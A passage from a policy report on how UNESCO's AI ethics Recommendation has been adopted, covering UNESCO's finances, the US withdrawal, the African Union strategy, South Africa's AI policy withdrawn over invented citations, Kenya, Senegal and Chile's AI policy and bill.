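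Some evidence suggests that UNESCO gives good advice. MOPAN (2025), a network of 21 governments that assesses the international organisations its members fund, concluded that UNESCO "excels" at policy advice and that this help is in high demand. It also noted that successive evaluations had found that UNESCO's support for policy and training was effective. MOPAN singled out the AI Recommendation as an example of foresight, partly because it provided for practical tools from the start.

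MOPAN assessed UNESCO as a whole, and education is by far UNESCO's largest programme, so the praise may not apply equally to the readiness assessments. MOPAN's members are all high-income countries, and those who pay for a service can judge its quality differently from those who receive it. The assessment also found that UNESCO still needed better indicators of what its work achieves, beyond the activities it completes.

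High demand is not very strong evidence either, since UNESCO helped create the demand for its earlier science-policy missions. And a government may accept a free assessment even if it would never have paid for one itself.

Still, the objection to Nigeria's workshop does not apply equally to all outside help. UNESCO sells no cloud services, and its team in Cambodia criticised a bill that the host ministry was drafting. A ministry can also get technical knowledge from one source and legal wording from another. It could ask Google's engineers to explain how a system works, publish their explanation, and have its own lawyers or an adviser with nothing to sell draft the clauses on liability.

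### What happens when the project money ends

Outside help often ends when the grant runs out. UNESCO's finances make this hard to avoid. Member states' dues fund its regular budget, and donors add voluntary contributions, usually earmarked for a particular purpose.

UNESCO came to rely on earmarked money after 2011, when the United States and Israel stopped paying their dues over its admission of Palestine and it lost about 22 percent of its regular budget. *Review of management and administration* (Goitsemang, 2026), an inspection by the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, describes how UNESCO cut staff and programmes and sought voluntary contributions. These grew from $392 million in 2016–17 to almost $1.1 billion in 2024–25, when the regular budget was about $685 million.

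Unlike most UN agencies, UNESCO receives no voluntary money that it can spend entirely as it chooses, according to MOPAN. In 2022–23, donors tied 59 percent of their voluntary contributions to specific projects and gave the rest for broader programmes. Goitsemang puts the tightly earmarked share at around 85 percent. The figures may differ because the two reviews used different years or definitions.

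UNESCO can use project money to hire people only for as long as the project lasts, and nearly half of its personnel work as consultants or on service contracts. When a grant ends, the person who knows which ministry withheld its answers during an assessment, and why, may leave. Staff can look for another donor, but that takes time away from advising governments. In 2022–23, half of UNESCO's trust-fund projects were worth less than $250,000 each. Together they brought in under a tenth of the money, although staff had to negotiate, manage and report on every one.

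Goitsemang warns that UNESCO could become a "project factory", where donors' preferences displace the priorities member states have agreed. Competition for funds adds to the pressure, and 73 percent of UNESCO's field representatives said they competed with other UN bodies. UNESCO has 50 regional and national offices for 194 members. In countries where it has no permanent presence, it takes part in the UN's joint planning only sporadically or not at all. If a government there shelved its AI roadmap, UNESCO would have no local official to ask about it.

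Donors can also pay for follow-up, and the McGovern Foundation's third project includes some. But UNESCO is poorly equipped to track what happens. Goitsemang found that it had no central system for following up its governing bodies' decisions, and that each of its five sectors did this separately. He recommended a digital platform for this by the end of 2028, "funds permitting".

UNESCO's Executive Board, the 58 member states that supervise its work between General Conferences, responded in 2026 by asking for the platform and for regular progress reports with traffic-light ratings, according to the Joint Inspection Unit's *UNESCO Executive Board Takes Action*. These should make it easier to see whether UNESCO's staff follow member states' instructions, but they would not show whether Cambodia had revised its procurement law.

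National governments can run into the same problem. Suppose a donor pays for Marovia's strategy, including two consultants, three workshops and a launch. The project closes after 18 months, having delivered everything it promised. The grant never included salaries for the ethics commission because they are a yearly expense. The finance ministry first sees the bill for them after the donor has left, and it has no particular reason to fund the commission ahead of nurses or teachers. Marovia is left with a strategy but no staff to carry it out, even though everyone involved may have acted in good faith.

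### The American withdrawal from UNESCO

The United States gave notice on 22 July 2025 that it is leaving UNESCO for the third time. The withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026, according to both Axios' *U.S. again withdraws from UNESCO, citing anti-Israel bias and "woke" causes* (2025) and Brookings' *What the US loses by exiting UNESCO*. Until then, the country remains a full member.

The United States is responsible for 22 percent of members' dues to UNESCO, but for only about 8 percent of UNESCO's total budget, which includes voluntary contributions. UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency* (2025) gives the 8 percent figure and reports the view of Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's director-general, that the organisation had already offset the loss of US funding. That may be true of the total budget, but the regular budget, which UNESCO can direct most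 freely, will still shrink.

The *Revised Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2026) of the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission, UNESCO's ocean science body, reports that in November 2025 the General Conference approved a regular budget of $610.0 million for the two years, about 11 percent less than in 2024–25. Members' dues fall from $342.7 million in 2026 to $267.3 million in 2027 because two states are leaving, one of which, Nicaragua, pays very little. The Conference also asked for a plan to spend only $534.6 million in case the departing states did not pay their dues for 2026, and it approved a one-off supplement of $31 million.

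The lower figure equals UNESCO's regular budget for 2022–23, when it launched the readiness assessment. A budget of that size would therefore not necessarily prevent UNESCO from running the programme, although prices have since risen and it has taken on assessments in dozens more countries.

How UNESCO makes the cuts may matter more than their size. Under the lower plan, its Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission would spend slightly more on staff than in 2024–25, but its activities budget would fall by 57 percent, from $9.0 million to $3.9 million. Early in 2026, a quarter of the commission's regular posts were vacant, and it could not appoint anyone until the Executive Board approved the budget, according to slides for its *Update on the Programme & Budget 2026-2027*.

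AI ethics belongs to a different part of UNESCO, the social and human sciences sector, which could fare better or worse. The sector is small and received 5.4 percent of the programme budget in 2022–23, or about $59 million over two years for all its subjects. If it also protects its staff and cuts its activities, it will need donors even more to fund new assessments and return visits to countries that already have a roadmap.

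*UNESCO Executive Board* (2025), Digital Watch's summary of the Board's October 2025 meeting, reports that Albania listed AI ethics among the fields where UNESCO should concentrate its work and called for a predictable budget based on members' dues. Türkiye, Botswana and Saint Lucia complained that UNESCO's staff had not produced the spending plan the Board had requested. Saint Lucia also urged the next director-general to make raising unearmarked contributions an absolute priority. But the African group, Britain and Argentina all supported a budget with no increase in cash terms, which would leave donors to pay for any expansion.

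## What happened after African governments took up AI ethics guidance?

African governments can follow a regional text as well as UNESCO's. The Executive Council of the African Union (AU), usually made up of member states' foreign ministers, adopted the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) in Accra in July 2024. UNESCO provided technical support, and the AU lists several UNESCO staff among the contributors. UNESCO's ideas can therefore reach an African ministry through the AU, even if nobody there has read the Recommendation.

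### What the African Union asks for

A "Call for Action" near the front contains five requests to member states, most of them about building an AI industry. The requests are to write national AI strategies and set up ways to govern AI; to train specialists and persuade them to stay; to declare AI a national priority and raise money for it at home; to support start-ups; and to develop regulation for the safety and security problems of advanced AI systems.

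The later chapter on governance makes more demanding proposals. The African Union wants each country to have a public register of the AI systems in use there. For each system, the register would list the people it might affect, any incidents it had caused, and how to complain. The AU also proposes standards for government purchases of AI, as well as independent bodies that can enforce rules and offer redress. It recommends UNESCO's ethical impact assessment by name. In Marovia, the widow would have been able to find out from a register that the scoring software existed and where to complain.

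The AU includes these registers in a list of actions without saying who should create them, and it leaves them out of its five requests to member states. A government could therefore do everything the AU asks of it in the Call for Action and still have no register.

*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes the African Union's AI strategy as non-binding guidance that could lead to a binding regional instrument. The AU already has a binding convention on data protection. For AI, it has so far only called for an African Charter on Trustworthy AI, according to the OECD.

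The African Union plans to carry out the strategy between 2025 and 2030. The first phase, in 2025 and 2026, is for national strategies, governance frameworks and fundraising. A review follows in 2027, and the main projects start in 2028. The passage on resources includes no funding figure. The AU hopes to set up a regional fund with money from development banks, companies and philanthropies, and to hold two forums on financing by 2030.

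Member states are to evaluate their own progress, including their budgets and targets. The AU also wants an African readiness index to track them. The index would measure each country against the priorities in its own national strategy, so a government that left oversight out of its strategy would not score lower for lacking it.

Governments can start following one piece of the AU's advice without new money or institutions: fully implementing the laws they already have, such as those on data protection, access to information, consumer rights and competition. The AU calls this "a crucial first step" and advises governments to look for gaps, such as the lack of rules for buying AI systems, only afterwards.

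### Where six countries stand

The AU's advice about existing laws matters because AI policy and data protection law have developed separately in all six countries below. Data protection laws cover any system that processes personal information, including most AI systems that make decisions about people.

| Country | AI policy text | Level reached by AI policy | Data protection law, and who applies it |
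|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Framework, 2024; draft policy withdrawn in 2026 | Policy text | 2013, Information Regulator |
| Kenya | Strategy, 2025 | Policy text | 2019, Data Protection Commissioner |
| Senegal | Strategy, 2023 | Policy text | 2008, data protection commission |
| Rwanda | Policy, 2023; ethics guidelines | Policy text, plus a centre that promotes AI | 2021, cybersecurity authority |
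| Nigeria | Strategy, 2025 | Policy text | 2023, Data Protection Commission |
| Zimbabwe | Strategy, 2026 | Policy text | 2021, telecoms regulator |

None of the six has clearly moved its AI policy beyond the second level, but each has a binding law that covers some of the same issues and a body that applies it. Some of these laws predate the Recommendation, Senegal's by 13 years.

The title of Yilma and Wodajo's study of the AU's approach, *Strategy as Governance*, also describes what national governments are doing. A ministry can use a strategy to claim the lead on AI, decide which problems matter, and show donors and investors a plan, all without a vote in parliament. A strategy is also faster to adopt than legislation and easier to revise when the technology changes. But citizens cannot sue over a broken promise in a strategy, and the next government can drop the strategy.

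### South Africa's withdrawn policy

South Africa has more universities, regulators and technology companies than most African countries, so AI policy should be easier there. UNESCO has assessed the country's readiness for AI.

South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies produced an AI policy framework in August 2024. The African Union had adopted its own AI strategy only weeks earlier, and South African officials had probably written most of the framework by then. The OECD's *South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework* (2026), a database entry that dates the framework to October, describes it as a first step towards a full policy.

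The department received 32 submissions on the framework, including from Microsoft, Huawei, the banking association, the Information Regulator, the Ethics Institute and a child law centre at the University of Pretoria. Companies had a say, as they did in Nigeria, but here they were commenting on a government text alongside bodies that might disagree with them.

On 10 April 2026 South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, published the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) for comment. The law firm Bowmans pointed out in *South Africa* (2026) that the draft was not binding law. Even the final version would have been a policy, not a law, although the department meant to base regulations and perhaps an AI act on it.

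#### What the draft took from abroad

The OECD clearly influenced the policy. The drafters quoted its principle on human rights and human-centred values as a full paragraph and introduced it as the standard for the policy's own guidelines. Their footnote gives no date and links only to the OECD's home page. They also took the idea of sorting AI systems by risk from the EU's AI Act, and acknowledged this.

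UNESCO's influence is harder to establish. The drafters listed the Recommendation among the texts they had considered, and UNESCO's ten principles as one of five international benchmarks. The others included guidance for securities regulators and a list of security flaws in machine learning. Several proposals match what UNESCO recommends. For example, people would get a plain-language notice when an automated decision affected them, and could challenge the decision.

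But the drafters cite a domestic source for this, section 71 of South Africa's data protection act, which deals with automated decisions and became law eight years before the Recommendation. The proposal could have come from UNESCO, the OECD, the EU or South African law, and the draft gives the best evidence for South African law.

Other parts drew on South African principles and institutions. The department wanted public bodies to use AI in line with Batho Pele ("people first"), the government's long-standing principles for public service. It also proposed an insurance fund for people harmed by AI when nobody could establish who was liable, modelled on the Road Accident Fund, which compensates victims of car crashes. This is localisation in Acharya's sense, since the drafters tied a general concern about accountability to an institution that South Africans know. The Road Accident Fund has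 been in financial trouble for years, however, which raises some doubt about using it as a model.

#### Seven new bodies and no budget

The insurance fund was one of seven new bodies. The others were a national AI commission, an ethics board, a regulatory authority, an ombudsperson's office for people who wanted to challenge a decision, a safety institute and a centre to monitor public services using AI. The department had not decided how independent some of them should be. For instance, it suggested the ethics board could be a non-profit company with either more or less government control.

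The passage on financial resources in South Africa's draft AI policy lists things to pay for, such as data centres and research grants, but gives no amounts. Under the draft's timetable, the government would finalise the policy in the financial year 2025/26, start designing the institutions and "secure funding" in 2026/27, and carry out everything still outstanding the year after. The financial year ends in March, so the department had missed the first deadline before it published the draft.

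The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies called the draft "a point of departure" and said it had deliberately kept some wording vague so that industry and experts could help define the terms. The draft also leaves some disagreements unresolved. One passage recommends foreign cloud services, and the next gives the "contrary view" that relying on them would endanger sensitive data. Similarly, the department set out four approaches to regulation (ethics first, flexible rules, economic growth, and alignment with global standards) and concluded that combining all four would be ideal.

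This is a reasonable way to start a consultation, but it means the government had not yet made the difficult choices, such as which of the seven bodies it would fund if it could afford only two.

#### Sixteen days

The public had until 10 June to comment. But reporters at News24, a South African news site, found that some academic sources in the draft's reference list did not exist. On 26 April, 16 days after publication, Malatsi withdrew the draft. He said the failure had "compromised the integrity and credibility" of the policy, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). In Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026), he said the most plausible explanation was that somebody had included AI-generated citations without checking them.

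ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) mentions as many as six invented references, while the law firm DLA Piper (2026) estimates that at least a tenth of the academic sources were invented. The department suspended two officials while it investigated. In September, Malatsi gave Whitehead (2026) a fuller account in *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*, whose title quotes the minister's explanation.

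Cabinet had approved the draft before publication, so the false references had passed through both the department and the cabinet without enough of the human oversight of AI that the policy called for. Most of the listed sources were real publications and submissions, and the invented ones do not make the proposals wrong. But readers could no longer tell which claims had evidence behind them, and the country lost a consultation in which people might have told the government what they thought of an AI ombudsperson.

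The episode does show some accountability. Journalists could check the references because the government had published them, and the minister withdrew the draft within days of the discovery. The department also told ITWeb that it was now enforcing an internal policy on its staff's use of AI. This response to embarrassment may be the clearest change in practice to come out of South Africa's AI policy so far.

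#### The redraft

Cabinet approved the withdrawal in June. A minister in the presidency, Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, said the rewritten policy should set national standards for the ethical use of AI, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026). At the time, the department planned to send a new draft to cabinet by November 2026 and publish it for comment in January 2027.

That plan has been delayed. The new draft should reach cabinet by March 2027, and the public will be able to comment only after that, according to *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026). The department had hoped to finish the policy by the end of that month, when the financial year closes, but this now looks impossible.

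Parliament has had little part in rewriting South Africa's AI policy. In late November, officials working on the rewrite told members of parliament that they had no mandate to give a briefing, according to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026). The members' committee was considering a proposal for a dedicated AI act at the time. An act would take South Africa to the third level and move the decisions from a department to elected members.

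South Africa's AI policy remains at the second level for now, based on the 2024 framework. South Africans who object to an automated decision can complain to the regulator under the country's binding data protection law. This option does not depend on any of the documents written since 2024.

### Kenya's strategy and its courts

Kenya published its AI strategy in 2025, and UNESCO has also assessed the country. The OECD lists a nationwide AI curriculum among Kenya's measures, though this policy is about skills more than ethics.

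Kenya's AI legislation started before its strategy. The Kenya Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society Bill dates from 2023 and was still pending when Okolo and Raji described it. It would set up a society to promote ethical AI and robotics, and would require licences for these technologies. Its five principles, which include privacy, accountability and human safety, could appear in almost any international text on AI.

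A licence is a stronger tool than a principle because a regulator can refuse to grant it. But Okolo and Raji report criticism that the bill takes too narrow an approach and lacks effective means of enforcement. Licensing might also burden the wrong companies most. A small Nairobi start-up would have to apply before selling anything, while a foreign company offering the same service online might never hear of the requirement.

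Kenya's 2019 data protection act has had more effect. The act requires an impact assessment before data processing likely to put people's rights at high risk, and it limits decisions made by computer alone. In October 2021, a month before UNESCO's vote, the High Court ruled that the government had rolled out a new digital identity card illegally because it had not done this assessment. In May 2025 the court ordered Worldcoin, a company that scanned people's irises in exchange for cryptocurrency, to delete the data it had collected from Kenyans. The Katiba Institute, a Kenyan group that litigates on constitutional rights, took part in both cases.

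These cases concerned identity systems and biometric data more than AI itself. Still, they are the closest examples in the six countries to what paragraph 53 of the Recommendation describes: a legal duty to assess a system before using it, with consequences for public bodies that fail to do so. Kenya had this duty two years before the Recommendation was adopted.

Kenya's AI strategy is at the second level, while its data protection law has at times reached the fifth. The law got further because it is binding, a court was willing to apply it, and an organisation had the lawyers to bring a case. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's findings on human rights treaties suggest that such an organisation would matter. A Kenyan group could quote the AI strategy in its next case, but it would still need the data protection act to win.

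### What Senegal has built

Senegal published its AI strategy in 2023, a year before the African Union (AU) published its own. According to the AU, Senegal's strategy is meant to contribute to the national development plan by training people, supporting AI that solves development problems, and bringing government and companies together. The AU's summary mentions ethics only in the aim of an "inclusive and trusted" AI sector. This fits the low safety rating that Iluobe and Selvan gave the strategy.

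In Senegal, money has gone into equipment and training. The OECD lists a national data centre in Diamniadio, a new town near Dakar, a supercomputer for scientific work, and AI training for the population. Its selection includes nothing from Senegal under AI governance. The country's start-up policy included a regulatory sandbox, but it was not yet operating by early 2026.

Not all of this resulted from the strategy. Senegal's president opened the Diamniadio data centre in June 2021, two years before the strategy and five months before the Recommendation. Strategies often include projects already under way, partly because these make the plan look realistic. An evaluator who counts those projects as results will overestimate what the strategy achieved.

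Senegal's strategy has also outlasted the government that wrote it, unlike Mexico's AI strategy. A new president took office in April 2024, and in February 2025 his administration launched its own digital plan, the New Deal Technologique. Spending on computing has continued under both governments, which suggests that politicians of different parties want data centres. It is less clear that anyone in power would object if the chapter on ethics were dropped.

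UNESCO found that some AI tools worked poorly in local languages. Senegal's government could address this with a stronger ethics policy, for example by requiring suppliers to test a tool in Wolof or Pulaar before a ministry buys it. This rule would be binding and fairly cheap. Senegal's AI policy has so far reached the second level. The data centre does not raise that level, because the levels measure adoption of the ethical guidance, and a data centre can run good and bad systems equally well.

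### Rwanda, Nigeria and Zimbabwe

In Rwanda, the AI policy came before the readiness assessment, which UNESCO launched only in December 2022. The OECD dates the policy to 2022 and the African Union to 2023, so the assessment can hardly have started the process, though Kwarkye found that the drafters did draw on the Recommendation. Rwanda also has national AI ethics guidelines and a Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, which the AU says is dedicated to supporting the government's use of AI. The guidelines are not law, and the centre, though a working institution, exists to spread the use of AI. Rwanda has therefore gone further than Senegal in writing down what ethical AI means, and has staff working on AI, but it has not yet reached the fourth level for oversight.

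The order of events in Nigeria is more complicated, because parliament and the executive acted separately. Four AI bills, merged into one package, passed their second reading in the House of Representatives in December 2024, months before the government published its final strategy. Okolo and Raji examined one of them, a 2023 bill to control the use of AI. It contains the familiar principles, as well as penalties and a duty to assess risks. Unlike the EU's rules, however, it does not separate high-risk systems from harmless ones, and it lacks the technical detail developers would need to comply. It also omits the OECD's principle of sustainable and inclusive growth, so it was not simply copied from the OECD. The strategy and bills together put Nigeria at the second level, and it could reach the third. Its regulators can already act when a law gives them the power. In July 2024 the competition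 and consumer protection commission fined Meta $220 million, partly over its handling of Nigerians' data, while Meta was helping the government with its AI strategy.

Zimbabwe is the best candidate for a strategy that followed UNESCO's work. The OECD lists one strategy from 2023 and another from 2026, but the earlier date is probably a mistake. The African Union did not count Zimbabwe among the countries with a strategy in July 2024, and neither did Okolo and Raji a year later. Tech Labari found it still at the stage of assessments and task forces in 2025. If the strategy dates from 2026, UNESCO's assessment came shortly before it and may well have influenced it. But by then the AU had also asked its members to write strategies, and more than a dozen African governments had already written them, so the timing alone does not prove UNESCO's influence. Zimbabwe has reached the second level,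 but too recently for anyone to judge what will follow.

### What holds governments back

In March 2026, officials from 12 African countries met in Nairobi to discuss AI governance. The OECD organised the workshop with the French development agency and Britain's foreign ministry, and wrote up the problems participants described. Some concern AI itself: computing power is scarce, the best chips are hard to get, and systems that work in a pilot fail later because nobody has money to maintain and retrain them.

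Other problems explain more directly why strategies remain at the second level. Several ministries share responsibility for AI, and the arrangements for coordinating them are new. Most countries have data protection and telecoms regulators, but these have few people who can assess an AI system. Trained specialists leave for better jobs abroad. Foreign aid is shrinking, and AI competes for public money with more urgent needs, where spending brings benefits sooner.

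Officials gave these accounts at a meeting that two donor governments helped pay for, so they had a reason to emphasise money. A lack of money does not explain every outcome in the six countries. South Africa is among the richest of them, but its draft failed because nobody checked the references, which would have taken one person a day or two. Rwanda is much poorer but has produced both a policy and ethics guidelines.

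The OECD advises governments to review their existing laws before writing new ones, and suggests that where regulators are short of staff, better enforcement may achieve more than new institutions. The AU gives similar advice about existing laws, but also recommends many new boards and councils.

South Africa's draft, by contrast, proposed seven new bodies. There are reasons to create some of them. The Information Regulator deals with personal data, but an AI system can do harm without using any, for instance by misjudging which bridges need repair. A separate ombudsperson might also be easier for ordinary people to find. But a new body needs a law, a budget, a building and a head before it can take complaints, whereas an existing regulator could hire a few engineers and begin. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock's work suggests, however, that hiring engineers would attract less notice abroad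 than creating a new body.

AI systems built abroad are harder to regulate than those built locally. The OECD mentions taxing the revenue that foreign companies earn locally and setting conditions for access to the market. South Africa's drafters wanted to set conditions, by holding foreign providers to local standards of accountability. A company might accept these terms to stay in South Africa but refuse them in Lesotho, where leaving would cost it very little. The terms would be harder to refuse if governments set them together, for example through a binding African charter.

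## What happened in Latin America?

In October 2023, ministers and senior officials from Latin America and the Caribbean met in Santiago, Chile, and again endorsed UNESCO's Recommendation, which their governments had accepted in 2021. The Cumbre Ministerial y de Altas Autoridades de América Latina y el Caribe's *Declaración de Santiago* (2023), or Santiago Declaration, went slightly further by committing the signatories to take the Recommendation's principles into account in their national policies, along with UNESCO's readiness assessment and ethical impact assessment. Twenty countries signed, according to *Chile leads regional initiative on ethical Artificial Intelligence* by InvestChile, the Chilean agency that promotes foreign investment.

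UNESCO and CAF, the region's development bank, had given the summit technical and financial support, which helps explain why the text closely matches UNESCO's. A footnote cites the Recommendation as the source of the list of principles. But the ministers also localised the text on a small scale, drawing on a declaration on AI issued in Montevideo in March 2023. They took from it the demand that Latin Americans help create AI and do more than supply raw data and low-value manual labelling. They left out UNESCO's sentence against social scoring and mass surveillance, much as ASEAN's members had rejected the idea that would have exposed them to criticism.

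The signatories made mild promises. They agreed to "begin an analysis" of whether they needed new laws, and to consider asking UNESCO and CAF for two more years of support. They also set up a working group, led by Chile, to prepare an intergovernmental council on AI.

A second summit, in Uruguay, produced the *Declaracion Montevideo* (2024), which credits the Santiago meeting with laying the foundations. At a third summit in June 2026, ministers made the working group permanent and agreed to meet every year, according to the OECD's database entry on the *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026). The entry does not mention the council. It describes the new roadmap for 2026–2027 as a move from planning to implementation, but the products it lists are a group of disinformation specialists, a playbook, an online course, a data standard, studies and workshops. A government could contribute to all of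 these without changing how its ministries use AI.

Meanwhile, the region has been legislating quickly. *Informe de Política Pública 1 Regulación de IA*, by Sistemas de Algoritmos Públicos, a research project at the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá, counts 716 regulatory instruments on AI in Latin America and the Caribbean by July 2026, including bills as well as binding rules. This legislating had already started before the Santiago Declaration, when Peru passed an AI law and Brazil's Senate began work on a bill.

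### Chile's readiness assessment

Chile hosted the first summit and was the first country to complete UNESCO's readiness assessment. Its government had already approved a national AI policy in September 2021, two months before the UNESCO vote. By 2023 the science ministry wanted to update the policy, mainly because generative AI had arrived in the meantime.

UNESCO hired a Chilean firm, Foresight Consulting, to carry out the assessment with the ministry, and the McGovern Foundation paid for it. According to Foresight Consulting (2024), busy officials gave the firm little time or insight when it approached them one by one. So on 4 August 2023 it helped form a committee of policymakers from different ministries and asked them as a group about their work on AI, without calling it an evaluation. Each then became keen to describe what their ministry was doing, and the consultants joked that officials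 did so even when they were not using AI.

Meetings like these help get officials talking, but they don't reliably show which systems a government is running. They did reveal some weaknesses. Ministries that already matched databases for welfare programmes had guidelines for applying AI to them, while others were just starting to explore the technology. The ministries also had trouble agreeing on priorities.

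About 300 people took part in the public consultation, which was held in workshops across six large regions of Chile. Each round table had a theme, such as work, democracy, regulation or the environment. Participants imagined several versions of Chile in 2050, then worked backwards to decide what the country should do now to reach the good ones and avoid the bad ones. People in the north talked about AI in mining, and people in the south talked about AI's effects on the environment. Many participants worried about depending on a few foreign companies, whose AI systems for health and education might work badly for Chileans because they were trained on other populations.

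Foresight Consulting acknowledges that people who attend such events are typically self-selected and may not represent the country. A later online consultation on the policy's ethics chapter drew 640 people.

UNESCO's *Chile* (2023), the report on the assessment, called for new data protection and cybersecurity laws and described the existing AI policy as a substantial commitment. It also found that Chile had no policy on AI and the environment, and little information on how the technologies in use affected children, women and sexual minorities.

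### Which recommendations did Chile follow?

Chile's government presented an updated AI policy and an AI bill on 2 May 2024, with UNESCO's director-general attending. UNESCO (2024) announced that both followed its recommendations. Índice Latam's *RAM Methodology* reports that the policy incorporated all the recommendations. The article quotes the consultants and Aisén Etcheverry, the science minister at the time, who said the recommendations had been invaluable in focusing the update.

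Everyone making these claims had taken part in the assessment and had reason to be proud of it. A better test is to check what happened after each recommendation.

| UNESCO's recommendation | What followed | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate the Recommendation into the policy's ethics chapter | A revised chapter on governance and ethics in 2024 | Policy text |
| Strengthen data protection law | An act of 2024, from a bill of 2017 | Passed, but a Senate committee has backed a delay |
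| Strengthen cybersecurity law | An act of 2024, from a bill of 2022 | In force, with a new agency |
| Create regulatory sandboxes | Testing spaces in the AI bill | Pending |
| Create a specialised body to oversee AI policy | Supervisory bodies in the AI bill | Pending |
| Ensure that AI has positive environmental effects | A section on the environment and climate | Policy text |
| Retrain workers whose jobs AI affects | A promise of training programmes | Policy text |

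Two recommendations became law, but UNESCO deserves the least credit for these because Congress was already considering both bills when the assessment began. UNESCO's report may have given the bills' supporters another argument. The recommendations that depend more on the report have not become law and so far appear only in a policy or a bill.

None of the seven has clearly been dropped. Two other recommendations are harder to trace. UNESCO wanted municipalities to write their own AI strategies and wanted a working group on AI and culture. Either could go ahead without a national decree. Etcheverry said the assessment had helped the policy deal with cultural impacts, but a paragraph on culture does not amount to the working group UNESCO recommended.

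#### European wording in a policy that credits UNESCO

The Ministerio de Ciencia published the official text in the government gazette as *Aprueba actualización de la "Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial"* (2025). The ministry credits UNESCO's assessment several times, both for the consultation and for evidence on skills and internet access. But the policy's definition of an AI system comes from the OECD, and most of its ethical language seems to come from Europe.

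The policy's first principle sets out seven requirements for AI systems: human control, robustness, privacy, transparency, non-discrimination, social and environmental wellbeing, and accountability. The EU's AI Act lists the same seven in the same order, and some of the policy's definitions are nearly translations. In both texts, for example, AI should be a tool that serves people, respects human dignity and personal autonomy, and works in a way that humans can control and oversee. Proportionality, the first of UNESCO's ten principles, is not among the seven.

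Most comparisons of national strategies lack distinctive shared wording like this, and here it suggests a source other than UNESCO. The UNESCO assessment gave Chile's ministry a diagnosis, a consultation and a reason to concentrate on ethics, but officials apparently looked to the EU for wording. A study that counted references to UNESCO in the policy would miss the EU's influence.

The policy is also weaker than its approval by government decree suggests. Most of its verbs are "promote", "encourage" and "strengthen", and the decree leaves the details to a later action plan. At the launch, the science ministry also announced a plan covering the areas in which each ministry was to act, according to Marca Chile (2024), the country's promotional agency. A different government was in office less than two years later.

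### The AI bill changes direction

Foresight Consulting noted in 2024 that AI policies in Latin America tend to be short-lived, but that Chile's first policy had survived a change of governing coalition because so many people had helped to write it. Chile's AI bill has now also been through a change of coalition and is doing less well.

Chile's 2024 bill sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, from unacceptable to no evident risk. It would ban social scoring, harmful manipulation of behaviour and, with narrow exceptions, real-time biometric identification in public places. Stricter rules would apply to systems used in education, employment, health and public order. A regulator could audit high-risk systems and impose fines of up to 20,000 UTM, an accounting unit (well over a million US dollars).

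Etcheverry said that the assessment's findings had gone into the bill, and Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con enfoque basado en riesgos gobierno presenta proyecto de ley* (2024) reports that the bill combines European rules with principles from UNESCO and the OECD. The ban on social scoring could have come from paragraph 26 of UNESCO's Recommendation, but the EU's AI Act also contains all three bans and the system of risk levels. CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas* cites the Senate's explanation that the EU law inspired the bill. The EU law alone explains the bill almost as well as the EU law and UNESCO's text together.

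The lower house passed the bill and sent it to the Senate. The bill's design had critics outside politics, including three academics at Chile's Catholic University. The subtitle of their *Ley de inteligencia artificial* (Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara, 2025) refers to the bill's "tensions and limitations". In March 2026 a right-wing president, José Antonio Kast, took office. His science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called the bill incongruous and planned to replace its whole text, according to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026). She looked instead to the United States and Singapore, which she saw as encouraging investment and innovation.

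Lincolao wants a more flexible law without risk categories and calls the choice between innovation and safety a false one (Cooperativa, *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA*, 2026). UNESCO's report on Chile had similarly called ethical governance "entirely consistent with innovation and economic growth". This guidance is broad enough to be quoted in favour of two opposite bills. The previous government took it to mean that Chile could regulate without losing investment, while Lincolao takes it to mean that Chile can loosen its rules without losing safety. The report offers her some support, since UNESCO recommended sandboxes and the round tables had asked for industry to regulate itself.

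UNESCO had recommended job retraining schemes. Lincolao plans to train workers, but she also emphasised teaching oneself, saying, "There's YouTube, there are classes."

Her draft proposed letting technology companies deduct the full cost of their investments from taxable profit at once, and the finance ministry then objected to the loss of revenue. The president's advisers and the ministry that handles legislation had legal and technical objections, according to Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA abrió nuevo* (2026). The proposed tax break fits Simmons and colleagues' description of governments competing for investment.

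The Senate's committee on science and technology waited for the minister's version but did not get it. In early November 2026 it unanimously approved the existing bill in general terms, which left the bill ready for a vote on the Senate floor. The committee set a provisional deadline of 4 December for amendments, and the ministry was supposed to submit its own by then.

Chile's AI policy therefore remains at the second level. If the new version removes the supervisory body, Chile will have plainly abandoned one of UNESCO's main recommendations for the first time. Corvalán (2026) reports experts' warnings in *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno en la ley* that the government must cut bureaucracy without leaving people's rights unprotected. These experts can quote the Recommendation against the minister, but the stronger objections so far have been the finance ministry's objections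 about money.

The data protection act may matter more to ordinary Chileans. It gives people a right to an explanation and human review of certain fully automated decisions, a right the widow in Marovia lacks. The act was due to take effect in December 2026. The Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026) reports that in October a Senate committee unanimously backed, in general terms, a proposal to postpone it until December 2027 to give companies and public bodies more time to prepare. The proposal would leave the act's duties unchanged and enlarge the new data protection agency's board from three members to five.

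### Do Chile's rules on buying and disclosing AI come from UNESCO?

Paragraph 53 of the Recommendation is mainly about how public authorities use AI, and more than 100 Chilean public services were already using AI by May 2024. How the state buys these systems and what it tells people about them are therefore better evidence of practice than the wording of a national policy.

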